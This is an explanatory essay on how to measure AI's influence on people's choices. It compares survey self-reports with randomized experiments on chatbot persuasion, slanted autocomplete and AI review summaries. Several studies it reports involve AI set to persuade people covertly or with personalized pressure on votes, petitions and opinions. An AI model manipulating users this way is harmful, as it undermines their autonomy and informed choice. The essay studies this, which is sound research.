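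Importance ratings can pick up a weak influence because respondents don't have to choose it over others. Winning the Issues' *Post Election 2024 National Survey* (2025) asked US voters how important various issues and news stories were in deciding their vote, on a scale from 1 to 9. Inflation and the cost of groceries averaged 7.22, and Donald Trump's trials and conviction averaged 5.07. The scale is tilted toward importance, since 3 already means "somewhat important" and the midpoint means "important". An average of about 5 could mean that most voters answered 5 or that equal numbers answered 1 and 9. The average also doesn't show which way the trials moved votes, because they may have mattered greatly both to voters who turned against Trump and to voters who rallied to him. A rating of AI's importance would have the same limitations, and there is no formula for converting such ratings into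 numbers of votes.

Asking people to divide 100 points among their influences looks more exact than it is, because the instructions fix the total at 100. Two buyers could each give an AI assistant 50 points even though it was a but-for cause of only one purchase. The first buyer would not have bought without both the assistant's advice and a discount. The second would have bought on a friend's recommendation alone.

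The swimmer's 20 points have another problem. She treated "waterproof" and "AI assistant" as competing reasons, though she learned from the assistant that the watch was waterproof. Kadushin calls it a typical error to mix factors of different kinds and make them add up to 100%. The remedy is to ask what attracted her and how she found out about it in separate questions, each with its own total.

### "Did it change your mind?" and "What would you have done without it?"

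Pollsters often ask people directly whether something changed their view. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, call this the change format and show that people often respond by reporting their level of support instead of a change in it. For example, someone who would never have voted for a politician may say that a scandal makes them "less likely" to, and the pollster records a change even though their likelihood was always zero.

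Winning the Issues asked voters whether what they had heard from Republican candidates made them more or less favorable to voting Republican. 45% said more and 47% said less. The same question about Democratic candidates produced the same figures. The matching numbers could reflect real changes in opinion, but a nearly evenly divided electorate would also produce them if people reported the party they already preferred.

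Graham and Coppock's alternative, the counterfactual format, asks people for their current view and for the view they would have had without the information. The researcher then subtracts one from the other. For a vote, the questions could be "Whom did you vote for?" and "Whom would you have voted for if you had not used a chatbot?" Asking every user, whichever candidate they chose, would measure both the net shift and the gross influence, at least as people perceive them.

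The two formats give very different totals. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* compared them in a survey about concern over COVID after a new variant emerged. With the change format, 39% said they were more concerned and 16% less, a total of 55%. With the counterfactual format, the figures were 17% and 8%, a total of 25%. Graham and Coppock also found that the change format gets the direction of an effect wrong far more often, and the four corrections in *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* did not change that conclusion.

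### Voters in 2026

Pollsters in the United States and Britain asked about AI and voting several times during 2026, with a different question each time. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports how comfortable 1,000 US adults, polled from March 6 to 16, would feel about turning to a chatbot for help in choosing a candidate in the midterms. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports how likely 1,892 respondents said they were to use various sources to learn about candidates. The polling firm Change Research surveyed them from May 5 to 10, and the sample was weighted to match registered voters.

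*How AI is shaping elections* (Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, 2026) reports a survey of 2,137 adults in Britain, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. The London School of Economics published the results on its British politics blog in May.

| What people said | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate | 37% | US adults (Verasight) |
| Reported that AI's answers changed their attitude to a politician | 19.7% | UK adults who had asked AI about a politician (Yousefi and colleagues) |
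| Likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% | US registered voters (Caucus AI) |
| Open to using AI to help decide how to vote | 14.1% | UK adults (Yousefi and colleagues) |
| Had used AI to help decide whom to vote for | 4.5% | UK adults (Yousefi and colleagues) |

The 37% figure reflects a feeling about something most people had not done. Changing the verb in the question can also change the answer a lot. In early April, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) asked 1,082 US adult citizens what publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do, and only 8% would allow them to "recommend how people should vote". Many Americans evidently accept help with a vote but reject a recommendation, though a chatbot's answer to a question about two candidates can easily be both.

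Verasight also asked why people use chatbots for political information. The wording, "what best describes your reason for doing so?", suggests one answer, but people could select all that applied. About 56% said they never use chatbots this way, 24% were checking something they had seen or heard and 23% were following a current issue. These answers don't explain why people voted as they did.

In Caucus AI's May survey, 21% of voters under 35 said they were likely to consult a chatbot about candidates, compared with 8% of those over 65. Undecided voters, whom a chatbot's answer might sway most easily, were less likely to say this (9%) than committed voters. Pew found that 8% of adults were using chatbots for election information by mid-October. Registered voters and adults are different groups, but some people who planned in May to use a chatbot probably didn't. Caucus AI also found that 62%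 of respondents expected to use Google Search, where an AI summary may reach people who said they would avoid chatbots.

The British figure of 19.7% covers only people who had asked AI about a politician, a use that 17.1% reported. If the 17.1% is a share of the whole sample, about 365 people answered the question and about 72 of them reported a change in their view of the politician, which is 3.4% of all respondents. Of those who answered, 10.1% said they became less favorable and 9.6% more favorable. The net shift of half a point can't be distinguished from zero in a group of that size. Some people may also have reported a dislike they already had before the conversation. Yousefi and colleagues themselves advise treating self-reported attitude change cautiously.

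None of these figures comes from asking voters whom they would have chosen without AI. In November's exit polls, big majorities of midterm voters opposed building data centers in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). That is an opinion about AI's infrastructure, and a voter who holds it may still use ChatGPT to plan a ballot.

Bogus respondents can also distort small percentages. If 3 people in every 100 say yes to everything, a true share of 1.5% would appear as about 4.5%, while a true share of 50% would barely change. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) calls people who make no effort to answer truthfully one of the most urgent problems in polls that anyone can join. Of the three screening methods Pew tested, matching respondents to voter files made the error larger, because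 it removed valid respondents. Pew had earlier warned that such polls can be especially misleading about young and Hispanic adults. Caucus AI recruited differently, through online ads and text messages, but its highest figures are for young voters and voters of color, so those figures deserve some caution.

### Students and shoppers

Researchers who ask about careers face the same choice of threshold. The Gallup and Lumina survey asked US college students whether they had changed their field because of AI and how much they had thought about changing it. A student who was already tired of accounting could truthfully report having changed because of AI or only having thought about it. An interviewer following Kadushin would first ask her when she began to think of leaving and what else attracted her to the new subject, then whether she would have stayed if she had heard nothing about AI.

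*AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, is the first round of a survey tracking attitudes to AI and work. From April 16 to 29, 2026, the polling company Opinium surveyed 1,000 university students in Great Britain and separate samples of the general public, young people and employers. Even if a question leads people to overstate AI's influence, a rise in reported influence from one round to the next can be informative, provided that the question's wording and position stay the same.

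For purchases, YouGov published its full wording. It asked "Have you ever used AI to do the following?", and 30% said yes to "provide product recommendations". Another 29% had not but would consider it, and 33% would not. Each person saw a random 15 of the 23 tasks, so only about 700 people answered this item, and its margin of error is wider than the ±3.9 points for the whole sample.

Health advice was at 30% on the same list, whereas Pew's February survey found that 20% of adults used chatbots for medical advice. YouGov asked about anything a person had ever done with "AI", which may explain much of the gap.

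YouGov's question does not cover the purchase itself. A version closer to Lazarsfeld's principles would start from one recent purchase and ask how the buyer heard of the product, where she looked things up and what she would have bought without the AI answer. The researcher would also have to find people who read such an answer and bought nothing. Kadushin shows why with the example of an advertisement seen by 100 buyers, 20 of whom bought because of it. Its impact is 20% among buyers, but if another 400 people saw it and did not buy, its impact among everyone who saw it is 20 in 500, or 4%.

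## How well people's accounts match measured effects

Kadushin's figure of 20 buyers in 100 depends on what the buyers told an interviewer. Researchers can check such accounts by running an experiment and also asking the participants who had the AI how much it influenced their decisions.

People's reports of being influenced by an AI are hard to check against the net effect measured in an experiment. Suppose the experiment finds a net shift of 10 percentage points, while 20% of the people with the AI report that it influenced them. The 20% could be about right, but it could also be far too low, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the net shift. The people who report being influenced may also not be the ones who were. Researchers can learn more by measuring each person's choice before and after using the AI, or by asking what people would have chosen without it and checking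 whether the answers still follow the AI's advice.

### Plausible reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked for a cause, people name something that would plausibly lead to such a choice. Their answer is right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and often wrong otherwise.

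In one study, 52 passers-by picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

The same habit can make people report an influence that was not there. Students read a harrowing scene from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Both groups were probably relying on a shared idea of how such passages affect readers.

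Psychologists disputed these findings. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that demand characteristics, the cues that hint to participants what a researcher wants to hear, undermine their data. Nisbett and Wilson also said they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life.

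People's accounts are much more accurate when they weigh features they can see. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants choose 100 times between two homes or two movies, each with nine listed attributes, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the correlation between reported and actual weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for movies. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

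Other participants saw all the same choices and earned money for guessing the weights correctly, but they guessed less accurately than the people who had made the choices. The choosers evidently knew something that an onlooker could not infer. The choosers' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, though, and none of the traits that the researchers measured explained the differences.

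The swimmer in the watch shop could probably report that "waterproof" mattered more to her than the color of the strap. Morris and colleagues tested this kind of knowledge. To estimate the AI's contribution, she has to imagine what she would have chosen if she had never asked the assistant, and their results give little reason to think she could do that accurately.

### Advice that people take for their own view

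Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, tested this kind of imagining. They ran their study in December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, when the chatbot argued at random for or against sacrificing one life to save five. US residents read one of its answers and then judged a trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it toward one person or pushes a stranger into its path. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a "moral advisor".

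People who read advice in favor of the sacrifice judged it more acceptable than people who read advice against it. In the version with the stranger, the advice reversed the majority view. Naming ChatGPT as the source made little difference. Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

The 80% is weak evidence on its own, because the advice may have left most people's judgments unchanged. The researchers also worked out what each person claimed they would have decided without advice. Because people were randomly assigned to the advice they read, these claimed judgments should have been about the same in both groups. Instead, they shifted toward the advice, much as the actual judgments did. Many people had evidently adopted the chatbot's position and believed it had always been theirs.

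Krügel and colleagues analyzed only the 767 of their 1,851 participants who later identified both the advisor and the advice correctly. The other 59% may have responded differently, and dropping people after the experiment has begun can make randomly assigned groups less alike.

When asked about the other participants, only 67% thought those people would have made the same judgment unaided. A poll that asks whether AI sways voters in general will therefore probably get a higher figure than one that asks respondents about their own votes.

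The counterfactual format that Graham and Coppock recommend relies on people knowing what they would otherwise have thought, which is a problem because people can misremember even what they used to think. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Many changed their minds, and when the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students gave their new opinion.

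### Autocomplete

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-3, which the researchers had set to argue for one side. In a survey afterwards, 35% of those who wrote alone said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant favored it. The effects were 0.22 SD for the favorable assistant and 0.19 SD for the critical one.

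The researchers then asked writers whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument. Among those who shared the assistant's opinion, 34% agreed that it had, compared with about 20% of the others. Both figures are higher than the 10-point net shift, so the totals don't prove that people under-reported. It is odd that people who already agreed with the assistant reported more influence, since they had the least room to change. But they also accepted more of its suggestions, so they could see its words in their own posts.

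Some of them may not have agreed with the assistant beforehand. The researchers asked for people's earlier opinions only at the end, so that participants wouldn't commit themselves before writing. The assistant had shifted these remembered opinions too, by 0.14 SD. If that figure is comparable with the 0.22 and 0.19, about two-thirds of the change in opinion had carried over into what people remembered thinking before. Some people the assistant had persuaded would then be counted as having agreed from the start.

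*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two experiments, which Dolan (2026) also describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing, some of them with an assistant that favored it. In the second, the researchers dealt with the memory problem by recording the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking.

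People with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a 5-point scale than people without it. In the first experiment, even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text shifted toward its position. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect than seeing them as suggestions.

Roughly three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, so at most about a quarter noticed the bias. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. The average shift can't show how many of them were mistaken, because it would be the same if half the writers had each moved one point or if one in eight had moved the full four points and everyone else was right to report no change. People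 who accepted none of the suggested text also shifted, and nothing in their finished essays would have alerted them to it.

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. If people could correct for an influence once they knew about it, the late warning should have reduced the shift. A pollster who tells respondents that AI can be persuasive probably won't get more accurate answers either.

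Warnings can work in other settings. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, found that people doing medical tasks followed fewer wrong AI suggestions when the researchers stressed the AI's risk of error rather than its accuracy. A careful person can catch a wrong medical suggestion, but a one-sided argument about the death penalty may contain no error to catch.

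### Amazon's review summaries

Shoppers are better placed than writers to judge AI's influence on them, because the AI summary and the customer reviews appear as separate blocks of text. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used this separation to compare each source's influence with people's opinion of it. Their 278 US participants imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend.

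For each product, participants first saw its title, picture and description. They then saw either Amazon's AI summary of the reviews or four actual reviews, and in the third stage they saw the other. After every stage they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it from 1 to 5. The researchers measured each source's influence as the change in rating right after it appeared. They had edited the summaries to create a positive and a negative version for each product, so the summary and the reviews sometimes disagreed.

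The AI summary moved ratings in its own direction by about 0.6 points on average. It had much more effect when it came before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had about the same effect in either position. The summary therefore has no single "true" influence to compare with a shopper's account.

At the end of each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. They put the AI summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases. For the likelihood of buying, the ranking agreed with the measured influence in 67.4% of cases. In 4.8%, people ranked the summary higher although the reviews had moved them more, and in 27.8% they made the opposite mistake. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

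| | Summary moved them more | Reviews moved them more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the summary higher | 10.8% | 4.8% | 15.6% |
| Ranked the reviews higher | 27.8% | 56.6% | 84.4% |
| Total | 38.6% | 61.4% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues write that the AI summary influenced people more than the reviews did in about 27–28% of observations. But their other figures put the share at about 39%, made up of 27.8% in which people failed to recognize the summary's larger influence and 10.8% in which they recognized it. By this count, people underestimated the summaries by more than the paper claims. They ranked the summary above the reviews in only 28% of the cases where it had influenced them more.

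Someone who answered "reviews" every time, without looking at the products, would have matched the measured influence in 61% of cases, only about six percentage points below the 67.4%.

These calculations assume that one source always moved a person more than the other. But when the summary and the reviews agreed, 55–60% of ratings did not change after the summary and 43–45% did not change after the reviews, so there must have been many ties. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers counted them. If they counted ties as agreement, the share of cases in which the summary had more influence is between 28% and 39%, and always answering "reviews" might have been right more often than the participants were.

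Helpfulness is also different from influence. A shopper can reasonably call a summary unhelpful because it contradicted four customer reviews, even though it lowered her rating before she read them. Asking shoppers "Which of these changed your mind most?" would have been a fairer test of whether they knew what had influenced them.

### People who notice and still move

In some settings, people's reports follow the measured effect. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 US adults with investing experience rank the stocks of three unnamed drug companies, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it tied its arguments to personal details such as their occupation, age, household and values.

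With these personal details, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them. Felt influence also rose, from 4.46 to 5.20 on a scale from 1 to 7. People recognized that the AI had tailored its case to them but still moved toward its ranking. Their ratings of its trustworthiness, intelligence and correctness did not detectably change, so a researcher who asked only about trust would have missed the influence.

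Self-reports also matched the direction of the measured effects when the researchers compared less and more experienced investors. The less experienced felt more influenced (5.14 against 4.29) and moved more on every measure, although the differences in movement could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests.

Elsewhere, people's sense of being influenced did not match how far they moved. People whose first ranking was further from the AI's moved further toward it (a correlation of 0.40) but felt hardly any more influenced (0.12, which could be chance). Part of the 0.40 correlation is automatic, because people who already agree with the AI cannot move closer to it. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Eder and colleagues in which people rated the AI that shared their opinion as the most persuasive, though it changed their opinions least. Similarly, Jakesch and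 colleagues found that people who agreed with the writing assistant were the most likely to credit it.

Every participant in the stock study talked to an AI, so the results can't separate its effect from the second thoughts people might have had anyway. Felt influence rose when the AI became more persuasive, but the results don't show how many changed rankings a score of 5.20 represents.

### Can researchers correct self-reports?

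People tend to underreport AI's influence when its contribution feels like their own thinking, as with a suggested phrase or a moral judgment they now hold. People who distrust AI may also underreport its influence, as the shoppers probably did. People tend to overreport influence when the question names a plausible cause, or when the change format lets them express an old opinion as a new one. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 55% of people who had watched a film while a power saw ran outside said the noise had lowered their ratings of the film, but the noise had no detectable effect.

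Both errors could affect the same survey. Yousefi and colleagues found that 19.7% of British adults who had asked AI about a politician reported a change in attitude. Some may have reported a change because they assumed that an answer they had asked for must have affected them. Others may have absorbed the chatbot's view of the politician, remembered it as their own, and reported no change. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the true share could be higher or lower than 19.7%.

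A correction factor would have to convert people's reports of influence into a measured effect. Nisbett and Wilson came close to calculating one. They had 81 students memorize pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the pairs doubled the average frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. For each target word, the researchers divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced. The result ranged from 0% to 244%.

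In the test with the highest ratio, the self-reports would have to be multiplied by about 0.4 to correct them, but in the test with the lowest, no multiplier would work because nobody had reported any influence. The correction varied this much even though the same students answered the same question in every test, so a factor taken from autocomplete experiments is unlikely to fit a poll about voting.

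Part of that range is probably chance, because a 10-point effect among 81 students means about eight or fewer influenced people for a typical word. The ratio can also exceed 100% even if students report accurately. The estimate of influenced students is a net shift, so it leaves out anyone who would have said "Tide" anyway but thought of it sooner because of "ocean", and who could truthfully report an influence.

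A correction specific to one setting is easier to defend. A shop that tests its own assistant with a control group could ask the same shoppers its survey question and compare their answers with the measured shift. It could then use the ratio between the two to correct later customers' answers, as long as the assistant, the wording and the kind of shopper stay the same. It could repeat the experiment from time to time.

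Without such an experiment, researchers can use self-reports to compare groups or track changes over time, if the error is about the same each time. The stock study gives some support for this, because the group that felt more influenced had also moved more. The 2023 autocomplete study is a reason for caution. People who agreed with the assistant felt more influenced by it than people who disagreed, and a pollster comparing the two groups could easily have concluded that it mainly persuaded people who already shared its view.

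## Experiments that assign people to AI advice

Researchers use experiments as the standard for checking self-reports, but an experiment's result also depends on what the AI is compared with. In one series of experiments, an AI moved people's opinions about 13 points further than a chat on an unrelated topic did, and about 5 points further than champion debaters did. Both figures correctly measure the AI's effect, the first relative to no persuasion on the topic and the second relative to skilled human persuasion.

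### The usual steps

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether an AI could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and the treatment of pigs. Their second experiment, in March 2026, followed the usual order:

1. The researchers recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked how much they supported a petition and the organization behind it.
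2. A computer randomly gave about 80% of them a conversation with an AI that had instructions to persuade them to sign. The others talked with an AI about something unrelated, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.
3. Each person exchanged 2 to 10 rounds of messages with the AI.
4. Participants answered the support questions again, and could then sign the petition on a separate website with their name and email address.
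5. The researchers told everyone what the study had been about.

People in the persuasion group were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people in the control group.

Researchers don't strictly need the first set of questions, because random assignment already makes the groups alike on average. But knowing where each person started lets them adjust for those differences and get a more precise estimate from the same number of people. The drawback is that people may stick to an opinion they have just stated, as Jakesch and colleagues feared.

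People who quit can bias the comparison. Of the 10,317 people the computer assigned to a condition, 301 left before the end, and the researchers removed 66 who failed an attention check. If opponents of a petition had quit the persuasive AI more often than the chat about sweeteners, the people left in the persuasion group would have been more favorable to the petition from the start. The losses were small, and the researchers found no sign that they differed between versions of the AI.

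Participants are also paid for their attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) notes that its experiment probably overstates the effect of a campaign video, because participants had to watch it. This is one reason effects shrink in ordinary use, as they did in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026).

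### Compared with what?

The control group supplies the counterfactual, so the researchers' choice of control group determines which "without AI" they are measuring.

If the control group gets no advice, the measured effect includes everything that comes with a conversation, even the extra minutes of thought. Having the control group chat with an AI about something unrelated removes most of these other influences, because both groups then spend time typing to an AI. But the control group still gets no information about the petition, and a leaflet might have supplied some of the same information as the AI.

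Many people who ask a chatbot about an election would otherwise have looked the answer up. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with internet search in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They first surveyed 2,499 eligible UK voters in the days after the general election of July 2024. Of the 1,024 who used chatbots, 32% (13% of all eligible voters) had used them to research current affairs or political issues before the election. When people were asked in the same survey where they had got their political information in the previous four weeks, only 9% named chatbots.

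The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,147 other UK residents on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They randomly assigned each person two of the four topics to research and either a chatbot or a search engine to use. Participants rated true and false statements about all four topics before and after their research, so each person's two unresearched topics served as a control.

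Doing research made people better at telling true statements from false ones. It widened the gap in belief between the two by 0.26 units in the study's statistical model, where 0.67 units correspond to about one point on the 7-point answer scale. The chatbot and search groups differed by only 0.02 units.

Doing research also moved people's political opinions toward progressive statements and away from conservative ones, by 0.23 in the same units. The difference between chatbots and search engines was again 0.02. Using a chatbot therefore changed political opinions compared with doing no research, but not detectably compared with using a search engine. The Georgia Republican who used to choose his candidates with a newspaper is closer to the second case.

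Luettgau and colleagues claim a little more than their data support. They decided in advance to treat any difference within ±0.05 as negligible. The plausible range for the gap between chatbots and search, from −0.09 to 0.13, contains this whole zone, which they count in favor of "no difference". But to show that the difference is negligible, the range would have to lie inside the zone. The chatbot's advantage in knowledge could be as large as half the effect of doing research at all.

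Some experiments compare AI with human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Other participants had an unrelated chat with ChatGPT.

| Who tried to persuade | Gain over an unrelated chat (points) | AI's lead over this group (points) |
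|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In each row, the two figures add up to about 13 points, which is the AI's gain over an unrelated chat. That total measures how much a conversation with a persuasive AI changes a voter's mind, provided the voter would otherwise have talked to nobody. A campaign deciding whether to replace its canvassers needs the 5.9-point figure instead.

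The AI's lead also depended on the length and speed of its messages. When the researchers limited it to human message length and typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours practicing against it and studying its replies.

Other experiments compare AI advice for one choice with AI advice for the opposite choice. Krügel and colleagues compared advice for sacrificing one person with advice against it. If each kind of advice moves judgments 5 points in its own direction, the groups end up 10 points apart, which is twice the effect of either kind compared with no advice.

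### An opinion, an intention or an act

David Rand, a professor at Cornell University, and his colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters before the 2024 US presidential election. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, 2,306 US citizens took part in late August and early September. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that participants stated their likelihood of voting for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports an average shift of 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris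 after talking with the chatbot that supported her.

The 3.9 points measure movement on the scale, not the percentage of those voters who changed sides. Every one of them could have moved from 10 to about 14 without changing their vote.

Rand gave a figure closer to a count of decisions, reported in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. About one in 25 participants in the United States reported a change in voting intention, as did about one in ten in similar experiments in Canada and Poland. Some people would probably have changed their answers without any AI. The US experiment took place two months before the election, and only about a third of the effect remained after one month.

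The chatbot's second task was to make its candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the opponent's supporters less likely to. Success could have changed the result of an election without changing anyone's preferred candidate, so asking people only about their preference would not have measured this effect.

Experiments on shopping also often measure only what people intend to do. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews.

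*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa et al., 2025), the paper behind this report, describes people as 32% more likely to buy, but 32 is the difference in percentage points. The relative increase is 60%, based on the more exact figures of 83.7% and 52.3% in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*.

The researchers picked examples in which the AI summary had drastically changed the tone of the review, for instance from negative to positive, so neither figure applies to AI summaries in general. The tone changed in 26.5% of all the summaries they tested. If each of those changes raised buying by the full 31 points and the other summaries had no effect, the average increase would be about 8 points. The true figure is probably lower, since some changes were surely milder and others may have made the product sound worse.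 Participants also spent no money, and people who say they would buy a radio often don't.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured actions, recording a signature only if the participant completed every step on the petition website. In their first experiment, in September 2025, the AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points. Participants could also donate from their bonus payments to the organization behind the petition, and the AI raised these donations by only 8 pence on average.

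They then checked whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. The researchers conclude that studies of opinions may be a poor guide to behavior. The correlations are weak evidence for this, because with eight strategies a result of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which left little variation to predict.

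The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, but it raised signing mainly among people who had. It evidently led many signers to act on an opinion they already held. If a pollster asked them why they signed, they would truthfully say that they care about child poverty, as Adam Johnson might name immigration, and the pollster would miss the AI's contribution. An experiment that measured only opinions would miss it too, because their opinions had hardly changed.

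### Advice and persuasion

Two experiments from 2026 measured real donations to charity and reached opposite results. In the last experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked with a professional fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more.

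Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how they would split the prize with the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Participants had rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice.

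The difference in instructions probably explains much of the contrast. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues told the AI to win donations by giving concrete facts about what the money achieves. Maier and colleagues told it only that a user would ask for advice. When they asked the same model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 tries. When advising people, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues think the model had adapted to the views of the people it was advising. Studies of persuasion therefore measure what AI can do on behalf of someone with a goal, and their results may not apply to people who ask an ordinary chatbot for advice.

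The advice may still have had an effect, despite the lack of a significant difference. A rough 95% range runs from people giving £10 less with AI advice than without it to £1 more, and £10 is a third of what people gave without advice. The comparison also combines the effect of the advice with any effect of committing to an amount early, because people who received advice stated a provisional amount before the chat, while the control group made their final decision straight away.

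Some people changed their donations by large amounts. In the AI group, one person cut the donation by £96 and another by £73. In the human group, two people cut theirs by £97 and £56, while a third gave £72 more. The researchers can't tell how many of these people would have changed their minds without a conversation, because they asked the control group only once.

The size of an effect also depends on when researchers measure it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new decision to give.

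### What chance assigns

Everyone in a group given a fixed leaflet reads the same words, but the words in a conversation depend partly on the participant. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, illustrate this with an imagined study of whether rude political conversation lowers people's faith in democratic institutions. The study randomly assigns some people to a civil chatbot and others to a rude one.

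A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll are both assigned to the rude group, and the chatbot opens both conversations in the same way. The therapist calms it down, and the rest of the conversation is fairly polite, but the troll replies with an insult and the exchange escalates. The conversations differ because of the two people's own characters, which probably also affect what they think of democratic institutions.

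Fresh and Shin separate five things whose effect a researcher might want to know:

| Cause | In the imagined study | How researchers can estimate its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned condition | Being sent to the rude chatbot | Compare the groups that chance created |
| Opening message | The chatbot's first line | Let chance choose the first line and keep everything else the same |
| Conversational policy | The instructions and settings that govern all its replies | Let chance choose the policy |
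| Single message | One insult in the middle of the chat | Let chance choose the reply at that point, or assume that nothing else explains why it came then |
| Realized conversation | The whole exchange as it happened | Extra assumptions, because the participant helped write it |

The effect of the assigned condition is an intent-to-treat effect because it includes people like the therapist, who hardly experienced any rudeness. If rudeness damages faith in democracy, including them makes the estimate smaller than the effect of a conversation that stays rude. The estimate is enough for a company choosing between two chatbots, because the company can choose only the chatbot and not how its customers respond. A researcher testing a theory about rudeness needs to estimate the effect of a conversation that stays rude.

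Scoring every transcript for rudeness and comparing the rude conversations with the polite ones would undo the benefit of random assignment. A user who trolled the chatbot may already have thought little of democratic institutions, and the comparison would count his opinion as an effect of the chatbot.

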